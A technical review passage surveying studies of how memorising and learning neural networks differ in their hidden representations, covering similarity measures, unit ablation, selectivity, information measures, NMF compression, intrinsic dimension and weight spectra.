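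*Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (2026) proposes a measure that compares only the order of distances, such as whether image A is closer to B than to C, so moving 2% of the points can change only a limited part of the score. The name "CKA" also refers to several calculations, and *A Framework for Standardizing Similarity Measures in a Rapidly Evolving Field* (2024) shows that they give different values on the same data. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) finds that CKA values have no intuitive meaning, so there is no natural threshold for a high score.

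### Sorting networks by corruption degree

Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024), in *ReSi*, tested whether similarity scores can tell networks apart by how random their training labels were. They trained networks in groups of five. They always included one group trained on true labels and one trained on fully random labels, and sometimes added groups with 25%, 50% or 75% random labels. They then compared every pair of networks at the last hidden layer using 24 similarity measures. A good measure should rate two networks from the same group as more similar than two from different groups.

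The results below are areas under the precision–recall curve, where 1.00 means every same-group pair ranked above every mixed pair. The image network is ResNet-18. The language network is BERT, which classified film reviews as positive or negative. The graph network is GraphSAGE, which classifies the nodes in a graph of linked items.

| Measure | Images | Language | Graphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
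| Projection-weighted CCA | 0.81 | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| CCA after dropping minor directions (SVCCA) | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| Overlap of nearest neighbours (Jaccard) | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| Cosine similarity after alignment | 0.45 | 0.99 | 0.42 |
| Difference between similarity matrices (RSM norm difference) | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Difference in activation magnitude | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.72 |

Random guessing would score about 0.44 with two groups of five, because 20 of the 45 pairs are same-group pairs, and about 0.17 with five groups of five, because only 50 of the 300 pairs are same-group pairs. Of the 24 measures, only the RSM norm difference scored above 0.9 in all three domains. It did much worse on some of the benchmark's other tests, and no measure did well across all six tests and all domains. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) also found no measure that was consistently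 best.

CKA's perfect score on images is hard to reconcile with Morcos and colleagues' finding that two memorising networks were as far apart as a memorising and a learning one. Equal distances should make it impossible to sort the pairs perfectly. However, the studies differ in design, dataset and measure. Morcos and colleagues used projection-weighted CCA, which made some errors in Klabunde and colleagues' test, so their finding may hold for that measure and not for CKA.

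The difference in activation magnitude, in the last row of the table, also sorted the image networks perfectly, although it compares only a single summary of the size of each network's activations. Networks trained on random labels can therefore have activations of similar overall size without representing the same images as similar. A high score would then correctly identify the memorising group without showing that its members had memorised in the same way.

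## Do individual hidden units behave differently?

Comparing whole layers avoids the problem of matching units across networks, but it hides what each unit contributes. Researchers have studied individual units either by deleting them and recording how much accuracy falls, or by measuring how varied their activations are. Deletion distinguishes memorising networks from learning ones fairly consistently, while the measurements of variety sometimes give opposite results.

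### Deleting units

Ablating a unit means fixing its output at a constant, usually zero, and leaving the rest of the network unchanged. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) ablated larger and larger random sets of units and plotted accuracy against the share ablated. In convolutional layers, they treated each filter as one unit.

The researchers expected memorising networks to be more fragile when units are deleted. A network that has found no shared pattern must store more, so it uses more of its units, and a random deletion is more likely to remove one it relies on. As a crude illustration, suppose the right answer for an image depends on k particular units and we delete 10% of all units at random. The chance that all k survive is about 0.9ᵏ, which is 81% for two units and 35% for ten.

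The experiment used a fully connected network on MNIST, an 11-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer ResNet on ImageNet, each trained with different shares of its labels shuffled. Morcos and colleagues measured accuracy on the training images with their given labels, because a network trained on random labels performs only at chance on test images. Every curve therefore starts near 100% and ends at chance. In all three cases, the networks trained on shuffled labels lost accuracy sooner than those trained on true labels. However, networks with more random labels did not always lose accuracy sooner than those with fewer, so the shape of a curve does not show what share of the labels was random.

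Ablation tests only the directions that line up with single units. To test other directions, the researchers added random noise to all units at once in the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, scaling the noise to each unit's variance. The memorising networks were again more fragile, so their fragility is not specific to deleting individual units.

The effect of ablating a unit also depends on the constant its activation is fixed at. Fixing a filter at its average activation did more damage than fixing it at zero, so ablation curves are comparable only if they use the same constant.

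### Ablation as a substitute for test data

Random labels force a network to memorise, so Morcos and colleagues also looked for the effect in 200 CIFAR-10 networks trained on true labels. The five that generalised best withstood ablation better than the five that generalised worst. But the networks differed in learning rate as well as starting weights and data order, and the learning rate could have affected both sensitivity to ablation and test accuracy.

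A second set of 192 networks covered 96 combinations of training settings. The area under the ablation curve had a rank correlation of 0.914 with test accuracy. When the researchers drew 48 combinations at random and chose the one with the largest area, it had the highest test accuracy 13% of the time and was among the top five 83% of the time. On average, its test accuracy was about one percentage point below that of the best combination. This is useful when labelled data is scarce, because the method needs only the training set.

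Dropout complicates the method because it can hide a memorising network's fragility unless enough units are deleted. Networks trained with dropout withstood ablation up to roughly the share of units that dropout had removed during training, whether their labels were true or random. Beyond that share, the random-label networks deteriorated much faster. Morcos and colleagues suggest that a memorising network can withstand ablation by keeping copies of what it has stored, but that training encourages only as many copies as dropout makes necessary. In the crude illustration, giving each of the ten units one copy raises the chance of survival at 10% deletion from 35% to about 90%, but at 50% deletion the chance is still only about 6%.

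*Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion* (Morcos and Barrett, 2018) proposes deleting hidden units to check whether a network is relying on memorisation. This works when comparing two networks with the same design and training settings. A single ablation curve from an unfamiliar network is not enough, because batch normalisation made networks much more robust to ablation even when all the labels were true.

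### Are selective units the important ones?

A unit is class-selective if it responds mainly to one class. Morcos and colleagues measured this with the index

(μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest),

where μ_max is the unit's average activation for its favourite class and μ_rest is its average over the other classes. A unit that averages 3 for ships and 1 for everything else scores 2/4 = 0.5. The index is 0 if all classes have the same average and 1 if only one class activates the unit.

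Selectivity was a poor guide to how much a unit matters. In the MNIST network, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from ablating it was 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 networks it was −0.428, mostly because of the early layers. Morcos and colleagues suggested that highly selective units might even harm a network. But they made these measurements on networks trained with true labels, so the results do not show that memorising networks have more selective units than learning ones. The paper also reports that batch normalisation reduces both selectivity and fragility, which makes it easy to misread the results this way.

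Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, objected that overall accuracy hides the damage to individual classes. They studied AlexNet and ResNet-18 networks trained to recognise objects or places. Deleting one AlexNet unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15. With 365 classes, even a 50-point fall in one class lowers the average by just 0.14 points. For more than half the units in the last convolutional layer, deleting the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. Deleting more selective units caused larger drops in the worst-affected class.

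Pooling units from different layers can also hide a relationship between a unit's properties and its importance. Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, ranked units by selectivity and, separately, by how much information each unit's activation gives about the class, then deleted them cumulatively in each order. Neither ranking identified the important units across the whole network, but both did within a single layer, at least for units that set negative sums to zero. This is an instance of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within each group disappears or reverses when the groups are pooled. Suppose deleting early units with selectivities of 0.1 and 0.2 lowers accuracy by 5 and 6 points, while deleting late units with selectivities of 0.7 and 0.8 lowers it by 1 and 2 points. The damage then increases with selectivity within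 each layer but decreases with it when the layers are pooled.

That does not settle the question, because Morcos and colleagues also looked at layers separately and found no relationship in the later ones. But they deleted only single units, which does little harm if several units carry the same information. Amjad and colleagues therefore deleted units cumulatively.

Intervening during training avoids the problem. In *Selectivity considered harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) added a term to the training objective that could reward or penalise the network's average selectivity. In a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, they cut selectivity by a factor of about 2.5 with no loss of test accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 with a loss of around 2%. In a ResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet, reducing selectivity raised test accuracy by over 2%. Increasing it lowered test accuracy in every network they tried. So an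 image classifier can learn well without class-selective units, and having few of them is not a sign of memorisation. This holds even if the particular units a trained network ends up with matter to particular classes.

### Following units through training

M-PHATE is a projection in which each dot is a unit after a particular pass through the data, rather than an input. Gigante, Krishnaswamy and colleagues (2019), in *Visualizing the PHATE of Neural Networks*, designed it to show how units change during training. It works as follows:

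1. After each pass, run the same set of inputs through the network and list every unit's activations.
2. Subtract each list's average and divide by its standard deviation. This removes constant offsets, such as the one behind an unbroken stripe in a heatmap.
3. Link the units within each pass. The link between two units has strength exp(−(d/σ)⁵), where d is the distance between their lists and σ is the distance from the first unit to its second-nearest neighbour. At d = σ the strength is 0.37, and at d = 2σ it is practically zero.
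4. Link each unit to itself at other passes, with strength exp(−d²/ε²). Here ε is a typical distance between versions of the same unit. Different units at different passes get no direct link.
5. Make the links symmetric and convert them into the probabilities of a random walk that hops from dot to dot.
6. Compare where walks from each pair of dots tend to end after a set number of hops. Place the dots on the page so that their distances match these differences as closely as possible.

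A network with 192 hidden units would produce 57,600 dots over 300 passes. In a network of that size trained on MNIST, the dots made large jumps early on and smaller ones later, and the dots for units that responded most to the same digit gradually moved closer together.

To study generalisation, Gigante and colleagues trained networks with three hidden layers of 128 units on MNIST. Six had true labels and different safeguards against overfitting, one had random labels, and one had images of random pixels. They measured the spread of the units in the picture by adding up the variance of the dots at each pass. They compared it with the gap between training loss and held-out loss. These are the results for six of the eight networks, from pictures made with training images only:

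| Network | Loss gap | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout | −0.09 | 59 |
| L1 penalty on weights | 0.02 | 77 |
| L2 penalty on weights | 0.04 | 35 |
| No safeguard | 0.05 | 28 |
| Random labels | 0.13 | 0.37 |
| Random pixels | 0.53 | 0.03 |

Networks with more varied units tended to generalise better. Across all eight networks, the rank correlation between spread and loss gap was −0.95, and −0.98 when the activations came from held-out images. Gigante and colleagues argue that a network has to pick out minute differences between similar images to fit random labels, so most units don't respond to most images and the units end up alike. They suggest that dropout has the opposite effect because units that are switched off at different times receive different training signals and become less alike.

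If the loss is the usual cross-entropy, the random-label network's gap of 0.13 implies that it had hardly fitted its labels, perhaps because the learning rate was only 0.00001. A classifier whose predictions are unrelated to the true labels of ten equally common digits has a held-out loss of at least ln 10, or about 2.3. Had the network fitted its random labels, its training loss would have been near zero and the gap at least about 2.3. So it was not a memorising network in the sense used here, and its low spread may reflect how little it had trained. The gap of 0.53 for random pixels suggests that the network trained on them had only partly fitted its labels.

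The spread is also hard to interpret on its own. One network with true labels and a penalty on activations had a spread of 0.47 in the version with held-out images, almost the same as the 0.42 for random labels. The dropout network's spread was 382 in that version and 59 in the other. Because the spread is measured from the picture, distortions in the picture affect it. In the 192-unit example, M-PHATE kept on average only 26% of each unit's ten nearest neighbours within the same pass, though the other methods in the comparison kept even fewer.

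### Entropy and mutual information

Bansal, Pruthi and Belinkov (2022), in *Measures of Information Reflect Memorization Patterns*, measured variety directly from the hidden units' activations. They distinguish two kinds of memorisation. In example-level memorisation, a network stores individual inputs and their labels, as it must when the labels are random. In heuristic memorisation, it relies on a shortcut, meaning a feature that happens to accompany the label in the training data. For example, if the digits 0–4 are all green in the training data, a network may classify digits by their colour.

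Their first measure is the entropy of each unit. They divide the range of the unit's activations into bins of equal width, usually 100, and find the share p of inputs in each bin. The entropy is

H = Σ p log(1/p).

It is 0 if every input lands in one bin, and it is highest if the inputs are spread evenly. The second measure is the mutual information between two units, or how much one unit's activation reveals about the other's:

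I(X; Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X, Y).

For example, suppose unit X is on for inputs 1 and 2 and off for inputs 3 and 4. Its entropy is 1 bit. If unit Y does the same, their mutual information is also 1 bit. If Y is on for inputs 1 and 3 instead, its entropy is still 1 bit, but the mutual information is 0, because knowing X does not help to predict Y.

If most units follow one shortcut, their activations should take few distinct values (low entropy) and resemble one another (high mutual information). A network that memorises individual examples should show the reverse. Bansal and colleagues tested the first prediction on digits coloured by class, film reviews whose labels matched certain adjectives, and animals photographed against a typical background for each species. Entropy fell and mutual information rose as the shortcut became stronger. For a language model that predicted occupations from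 biographies, entropy was lowest after training on the original, gender-skewed data, but it did not consistently rise as bias fell among the less biased versions.

To test example-level memorisation, Bansal and colleagues shuffled 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the labels in MNIST and in a set of film reviews, then measured entropy and mutual information on held-out inputs. On MNIST, entropy rose clearly with 25% of the labels shuffled, and mutual information fell. For DistilBERT, a small language model pretrained on other text, entropy rose only when a large share of the labels was shuffled. They suspect that pretraining made the model less likely to fit the noise.

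They then ranked the networks by each measure, neither of which requires labels, and by held-out accuracy. They compared each measure's ranking with the accuracy ranking using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. On shuffled MNIST, τ was 1.00 for both measures. On the shuffled reviews, it was 0.60 for entropy and 0.80 for mutual information.

The two kinds of memorisation move the measures in opposite directions, so high entropy is a bad sign if the danger is wrong labels but a good sign if the danger is a shortcut. Bansal and colleagues say that a user must either know which kind to expect or have a network that generalises well for comparison. A network that memorises in both ways could have unremarkable values. Networks of different depths also have entropies on different scales. On shuffled MNIST, both measures correlated at 0.94 or more with the size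 of the network's weights, so there they may add little to measuring the weights, which is much simpler.

### Units that divide a class between them

A class usually contains several kinds of image, and different units may respond to different kinds. *Towards Understanding The Winner-Take-Most Behavior Of Neural Network Representations* (Peiffer, Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer, 2026) studies how this happens, using artificial data. Each input was a list of 500 numbers in which one of 30 patterns set five entries to 1, with random noise added to every entry. The 30 patterns were grouped into two classes. The network had 1,000 hidden units and was trained with labels for the classes but not for the patterns.

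The researchers recorded each unit's weighted sum before negative values were set to zero. In the units with the most influence on the output, training raised the sums for patterns that began with slightly larger ones and lowered the sums for other patterns of the same class. They call this "winner-take-most". After training, a unit could separate two patterns of one class more strongly than it separated the classes.

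Their explanation is based on difficult inputs, whose noise makes them look like the other class. By about the sixth pass, the network classified the easy inputs correctly, and the difficult ones dominated the training signal. The resulting weight changes shifted a given unit's response to whole patterns in the wrong direction. Patterns that already activated the unit strongly could counteract this shift, because an input affects a unit's weights only when the unit's output is above zero. Other units then had to classify the patterns that could not. When the researchers stopped setting negative sums to zero, used a single hidden unit or reduced the noise, the units sorted inputs only by class and accuracy fell to about 80%.

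The comparison between learning and memorising is the weakest part of the paper. Both networks were trained on true labels, but the "memorising" one had noisier inputs, with a standard deviation of 1.2 instead of 0.4. The researchers assumed that heavy noise would hide the patterns and leave the network to memorise. The sum of a pattern's five entries is 5 plus noise, which has a standard deviation of about 0.9 in the cleaner data and 2.7 in the noisier data, so the patterns were much harder to find but still there. The researchers followed the unit with the strongest connection to the output in each network and reported a qualitative difference in how it treated the patterns. This does not show how units would behave in a network trained on random labels.

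Experiments on photographs give better evidence that dividing up a class is associated with learning. Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer (2021), in *Intraclass clustering*, trained more than 500 networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with different settings, most of which reached nearly 100% training accuracy. For each class, they divided the standard deviation of a unit's weighted sums within the class by its standard deviation over the whole dataset, and averaged the 30 highest ratios. On CIFAR-100's 20 broad classes, this score had an average Kendall correlation of 0.73 with generalisation when they varied one setting at a time. The best of the rival measures, which test how sensitive the loss is to changes in the weights, reached 0.47. Using only the highest ratio per class still gave a correlation of 0.78 for the CIFAR-10 networks.

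This score could be misleading if the labels were random. Each labelled class would then contain every kind of image, so a unit that responds to ships would vary about as much within a class as over the whole dataset. Its ratio would be close to 1 whether or not the network had learned anything useful.

### Does variety indicate learning or memorising?

Gigante and colleagues found less variety among hidden units when networks were trained on random labels, whereas Bansal and colleagues found more. Both used MNIST and fully connected networks with three layers, so different data doesn't explain the contradiction. I put more weight on Bansal and colleagues' result because the random-label network in Gigante and colleagues' M-PHATE experiment had barely fitted its labels. Bansal and colleagues used a learning rate 100 times as high. They also included partly shuffled labels, where falling held-out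 accuracy is reasonable evidence that a network is fitting noise.

The remaining disagreement comes from what each measure counts as variety. Suppose one unit is on for striped cats and off for plain ones, and another is on for an arbitrary half of the cats. Both have the same entropy, but only the first responds to a pattern that new cats will share. Amjad and colleagues similarly note that a unit can vary a great deal with a feature irrelevant to the task. Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer's score increases with variation within a class. In networks trained on true labels, much of that variation seems to follow real kinds of image, but there is no similar reason to expect this in networks trained on random labels.

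Ablation avoids this ambiguity because it measures how deleting units changes the network's answers, but it can fail to detect a shortcut. If nearly all the units respond to the colour of a digit, they duplicate one another, and deleting many of them should do little harm. The network would look robust but fail when the colours changed. Morcos and colleagues tested generalisation only on images from the same source as the training data, where such a shortcut would still work.

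## Are a memorising network's representations more complex?

A learning network can treat most images of ships alike, so a few patterns per class might describe nearly all of a layer's responses to its training images. A memorising network has to store thousands of unrelated pairs of images and labels, which should require more patterns, or more directions of variation in the activations.

A memorising network's representations cannot be more complex in every layer. Neural collapse leaves one tight cluster per given label in the last hidden layer even when the labels are random, and Stephenson and colleagues found that the manifold dimension of mislabelled images falls in the late layers. Any extra complexity should therefore appear earlier in the network, or on held-out images. The answer also depends on how we measure complexity, and the measures below do not all count the same thing.

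### Factorising the activations of one class

Collins, Bigdeli and Süsstrunk (2018), in *Detecting Memorization in ReLU Networks*, counted patterns in the activations of images that share a label. A ReLU sets a unit's negative sums to zero. If 50 images switch exactly the same units on and off, we could delete the inactive units, drop the ReLU and get the same activations, so the layer only forms weighted sums for those images. The more the on-off patterns differ between images, the further the layer is from this simple case. Collins and colleagues expected the deep layers of a learning network to be close to the simple case for images of one class.

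To measure this, they write the activations A of a batch, with one row per image and one column per unit, as an approximate product

A ≈ UV,

where U has k columns, V has k rows, and neither contains a negative number. Each row of V is a pattern across the units, and U gives the strength with which each image uses each pattern. This is called non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF). The smallest k that reproduces A exactly is its non-negative rank.

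Here are invented activations for four training images that all have the given label "ship":

| Image | Learning network, units 1–4 | Memorising network, units 1–4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 1 0 0 | 1 1 0 0 |
| 2 | 4 2 0 0 | 0 1 1 0 |
| 3 | 2 1 0 0 | 0 0 1 1 |
| 4 | 6 3 0 0 | 1 0 0 1 |

One pattern, (2, 1, 0, 0), with strengths 1, 2, 1 and 3, reproduces the learning network's table exactly. The memorising network's table needs four patterns. Patterns can only be added together, so none can put a positive value in a cell that should be zero. Any two images share at most one active unit and no three share any, so each pattern can cover at most two of the table's eight 1s.

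Without the ban on negative numbers, three patterns would be enough, because image 4 equals image 1 minus image 2 plus image 3. Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions of greatest variation, allows negative numbers, so it compresses a table like this further than NMF does.

With k = 1, the closest approximation to the memorising network's table has ½ in every cell. For all four images, the next layer then receives the same activations, which none of the images originally produced. The memorising network's answers may well change as a result, while the learning network's stay the same.

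Finding the exact non-negative rank of a large matrix is impractical, and slight noise in the activations would raise it. Collins and colleagues instead replace a layer's activations with their best non-negative approximation of rank k, run the rest of the network, and record its accuracy. They repeat this for a range of k and take the area under the curve of accuracy against k. A large area means a few patterns are enough to keep the network accurate. In convolutional layers, each position in each image gets its own row, so 50 images with 8-by-8 grids of responses would make a matrix of 3,200 rows.

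### Sixty networks, layer by layer

Collins and colleagues trained 60 convolutional networks with 11 layers each on CIFAR-10. They used six corruption levels from 0% to 100% and trained ten networks at each level, each from different starting weights. All 60 networks fitted their training labels perfectly. The researchers then compressed each layer separately, using one batch of 50 images per class.

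When fewer than all the labels were corrupted, the networks went through the same three phases. Up to the sixth layer, in what Collins and colleagues call feature extraction, the curves were similar at every degree of corruption. From the sixth to the tenth layer, networks trained with more corrupted labels lost accuracy sooner as k fell, which the researchers attribute to memorisation. In the eleventh layer, images with the same given label clustered together, as expected just before the output.

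Networks trained on fully random labels were an exception, because the whole process moved to earlier layers. Comparing a single layer can therefore rank them wrongly against networks trained on partly random labels. When Collins and colleagues compressed the last three convolutional layers together, the curves reflected the degree of label corruption. Compression also revealed memorisation in a fully connected network trained on pictures of clothing, and in convolutional networks trained on house numbers and on recordings of city sounds.

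Part of the difference could come from how the batches were chosen. The researchers evidently group images by given label, since they expect images with the same label to cluster. With fully random labels, a batch of 50 images labelled "ship" contains about five from each of the ten true classes. Even a learning network's middle layers would need more patterns for that batch than for 50 images of real ships, and Collins and colleagues found that mixed-class batches are harder to compress than single-class ones. Compressing the same mixed set of images in both networks would separate this effect from the effect of training on the layers.

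Two further experiments avoid the problem by using only true labels. In the first, Collins and colleagues trained 96 CIFAR-10 networks with different batch sizes, weight decay and optimisation methods. The area under the NMF curve correlated with error on new images at −0.82, compared with −0.61 for random ablation. The paper gives the PCA correlation as −.064, evidently a slip for −0.64, since it ranks PCA between the other two. PCA was also worse at detecting random labels, because it preserved accuracy at small k in every network.

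In the second experiment, Collins and colleagues followed three networks through about 20 passes over CIFAR-10. Test error began to rise after about the fifth pass, and the area under the NMF curve reached its first peak at almost the same time. Someone without held-out data could use that peak to decide when to stop training, but could recognise it only after the curve had fallen. Collins and colleagues found the peak by smoothing the curves over two passes on either side.

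The method can also compare classes within one trained network. For VGG-19 with its published ImageNet weights, the area for each of 50 classes had a correlation of 0.78 with test accuracy on that class. Keeping only a few patterns raised accuracy on single-class batches above what it was without compression.

Collins and colleagues also reversed the procedure, removing the main patterns and passing on only what was left. Networks trained on true labels lost the most accuracy. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues had found that such networks were robust to the deletion of random units. Both results make sense if a learning network relies on a few patterns spread over many units. Deleting a random unit barely damages these patterns, while removing the patterns leaves little for later layers to use.

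### Estimating the dimension of a layer

The intrinsic dimension of a set of activations is the smallest number of coordinates that can describe it, even if the set is curved. A spiral of wire has an intrinsic dimension of 1 because the distance along the wire identifies each point, although PCA would find three directions.

A common estimator, TwoNN, needs only the distances r₁ and r₂ from each input to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours in the layer. For n inputs, the estimate is

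d ≈ n / Σ ln(r₂/r₁).

In a high-dimensional space, there is a lot of room just beyond the nearest neighbour, so the second-nearest tends to be only slightly further away. If it is typically about 10% further, the average logarithm is about 0.1 and the estimate is about 10. If it is typically about 1% further, the estimate is about 100.

In *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks*, Ansuini, Laio and colleagues (2019) estimated the intrinsic dimension of the representations at successive layers of image classifiers. In networks trained on true labels, it was orders of magnitude smaller than the number of units, and it rose over the early layers and fell over the final ones. Its value in the last hidden layer predicted test accuracy. This pattern did not appear in untrained networks or in networks trained on randomised labels. PCA did not reveal the pattern, so they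 concluded that networks that generalise place the data on low-dimensional but curved surfaces.

This supports the intuition. Related evidence comes from how representations change during training. *Autoencoders with Intrinsic Dimension Constraints for Learning Low Dimensional Image Representations* (2023) cites work in which intrinsic dimension shifted when networks began to overfit noisy labels.

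We are less certain what the estimators measure. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) points out that stretching one coordinate can make an estimator miss the others. Suppose we scatter 500 points over a strip 1,000 units long and 1 unit wide. Neighbouring points are about 2 units apart along the strip, which is more than its width, so the estimated dimension is close to 1 although the strip is two-dimensional. A layer that undid the stretching would raise the estimate without changing the true dimension. This could explain the rise in the early layers.

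*Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) argues that the common estimators are heavily biased in high dimensions, and proves that they do not track the true dimension of a network's layers. The rise and fall in estimated dimension that almost every study reports may therefore reflect the distances between neighbouring points more than the number of coordinates needed to describe them.

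An estimator that gets the dimension wrong can still tell twin networks apart if it gives consistently different values for learning and memorising. But a high value from such an estimator would not show that the memorising network uses more directions. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) found that the profiles also differ qualitatively between architectures.

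### Features from fifty networks at once

Jamroż, Kurdziel and Opala (2020), in *A Bayesian Nonparametrics View into Deep Representations*, measured the variety of features that a group of networks learns. They trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and Mini-ImageNet, a reduced ImageNet, with 50 different sets of starting weights for each design and condition. All the memorising networks for a dataset were trained on the same random shuffle of the labels.

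The researchers recorded each filter's average response to every test image, which gives one column of the hidden-layer representation. They pooled the columns from the same layer of all 50 networks and compressed each column to at most 80 numbers. Next, they fitted a model that describes the columns as a mixture of bell-shaped clouds and lets the data determine how many clouds there are. If p is the fitted distribution, the complexity is

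KL(p ‖ m),

the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the plainest alternative, m. This is a single bell-shaped cloud with the same average and the same variance along each axis, but no correlation between axes.

In one dimension, two equal clumps centred on −1 and 1, each with a standard deviation of 0.1, score about 1.6. A single bell-shaped cloud scores 0, and so does one that spreads independently along all 80 axes. The measure therefore detects clumps and correlations but is unaffected by the number of directions alone.

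Jamroż and colleagues found that networks trained on random labels had much more complex distributions of features than networks trained on true labels. This held across the designs they tested, which had 8 or 11 layers and various widths. But they pooled features from 50 networks, so the result is weak evidence about any single network. The pooled distribution could be complex even if each memorising network learned a fairly simple set of features, as long as every set was different. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio had found that memorising networks differ more from one another in their later layers, and some of the extra complexity may come from these differences.

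High complexity does not prove memorisation either. Dropout usually raised complexity, in narrow networks almost to the level seen with random labels, even though the dropout networks were trained on true labels and generalised. Jamroż and colleagues conclude that a network can generalise without a simple representation. Deep, narrow networks trained on true labels without regularisation also had raised complexity in their middle layers. Training on randomly altered copies of the images removed this increase.

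Complexity can also vary greatly within one learning network. In *Neural Representations Reveal Distinct Modes of Class Fitting in Residual Convolutional Networks*, Jamroż and Kurdziel (2022) applied the same measure to each class separately, this time modelling how images are distributed in a layer. In ResNets trained on true labels, the classes fell into two groups in the deeper layers. Classes in one group formed several compact, separate clumps and had much higher complexity than classes in the other, though their images were no closer together on average. A class's group was related to how far its training examples had been memorised. The classes did not split this way in a plain convolutional network.

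### Counting the pieces of the function

Another measure, the number of activation regions, gives a much smaller difference. For a given set of weights, each input switches some ReLU units on and leaves the rest off. An activation region is a set of inputs that share the same on-off pattern, and within it the network's output is a single weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. If the input is a single number and three units each switch once, at different values, there are four regions. Deep networks can in principle have exponentially many regions, and a network that has to give unrelated answers to similar inputs would seem to need many.

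Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, proved that the average number is far smaller for networks with random weights, as long as the gradients and the distribution of the units' switching points stay within limits. For a network with N units and d input numbers, where N is at least d, the average number of regions per unit of volume is at most

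(TN)^d / d!,

where T is a constant. Depth does not appear in the formula. For the total number along a line or across a plane, their reasoning predicts about N and N²/2.

They then tried to increase the number of regions by making networks memorise. They trained a network with three layers of 32 units on MNIST with different shares of the labels randomised, 40 times per setting, and counted regions along 100 lines through input space. The prediction for 96 units is about 96 regions. Noisier labels produced only slightly more regions, and the number stayed within a small constant factor of its value before training at every noise level.

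A second experiment used random points on a plane with random binary labels, where the prediction is 96²/2 = 4,608. Again, the number rose a little with the amount to memorise, until the task became too hard and training failed. Changing the learning rate did not increase the number much.

The MNIST network had only about 27,600 parameters, so it is unlikely to have fitted fully random labels for all 60,000 of MNIST's training images. Each line passed through a digit and the all-black image. The units' switching points start out very close to the all-black image, so at first a line crosses most of its region borders there, far from any digit.

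These results are compatible with those of Collins and colleagues, who looked at where the training images fall among the regions. Two networks can divide the input space into the same number of regions even if one puts most ships into regions with similar on-off patterns and the other scatters them. Hanin and Rolnick's count includes regions that contain no images, so it could stay nearly constant while the representation of the training images changes a lot.

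### The rank of the weights

Some of the largest reported differences are in the weights. *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2018) restricts training to a set number of random directions in weight space and finds how many are needed to reach 90% of normal performance. A fully connected network needed 750 directions to learn MNIST with true labels, and 190,000, or 3.8 per image, to memorise random labels for 50,000 MNIST images. The first figure is based on accuracy on held-out images and the second on training accuracy, but this hardly explains a 250-fold gap.

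However, the complexity of a layer's weights doesn't determine the complexity of its representations. Suppose three units receive the same number x and compute max(0, x), max(0, x − 1) and max(0, x − 2). Their weights are identical, so the weight matrix has rank 1, but the inputs 1, 2 and 3 produce the activations (1, 0, 0), (2, 1, 0) and (3, 2, 1), which form a matrix of rank 3. Conversely, a layer that copies each pixel to its own unit has full-rank weights, but showing it one photograph at different brightnesses changes its activations along only one direction.

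Loftus (2026), in *Spectral Signatures of Data Quality*, trained a fully connected network on MNIST with either true or shuffled labels, until training accuracy exceeded 99%. For a weight matrix W with m rows, he computed the eigenvalues of WᵀW/m, which show how strongly W acts along different directions. An outlier is an eigenvalue above the range expected from random weights like the network's initial ones. In the first weight matrix, which connects the pixels to 512 units, 6.4% of the eigenvalues were outliers with true labels and 76% with shuffled ones.

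The effective rank appears to contradict this. Loftus divides each eigenvalue by the total to get shares pᵢ, and computes

exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ) / n,

where n is the number of eigenvalues. The result is 1 if all the eigenvalues are equal and 1/n if only one is above zero. It was 0.72 before training, 0.61 after training on true labels and 0.47 after training on shuffled labels. So the memorising network had far more outliers but a lower effective rank.

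The two are compatible because the first counts the eigenvalues above a line and the second measures how evenly the total is spread across all the eigenvalues. Suppose ten eigenvalues start at 1 and the line is at 2. If learning raises one of them to 5, 10% are outliers and the effective rank is 0.79. If memorising raises one to 40 and six others to 3, 70% are outliers, but one direction accounts for two-thirds of the total and the effective rank is only 0.39.

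Yunis (2026), in the thesis *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, reports the opposite order for effective rank. In a fully connected network, a VGG and an LSTM (a network for sequences), the inner layers had a higher effective rank after training on random labels than on true ones. The two works differ in layer, formula and training:

| Work | Network and weights | Effective rank, true labels | Effective rank, random labels |
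|---|---|---|---|
| Loftus | Fully connected, MNIST, first layer | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Loftus | Convolutional, CIFAR-10, first fully connected layer | 0.691 | 0.933 |
| Yunis | Fully connected, VGG and LSTM, inner layers | Lower | Higher |

The layer is the most likely explanation for the reversed order. Loftus's two rows use the same formula but give opposite orders, so the order can reverse without a change in formula. His convolutional result comes from a layer deep inside the network and agrees with Yunis. But he changed the architecture and dataset along with the layer, so this comparison does not isolate the layer's effect.

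Normalisation in the narrow sense cannot explain a difference between Yunis and Loftus in which network scores higher. Yunis divides the entropy by the matrix's rank, while Loftus exponentiates it and divides by the number of eigenvalues. Twin networks have matrices of the same shape and normally the same rank, so neither step changes their order.

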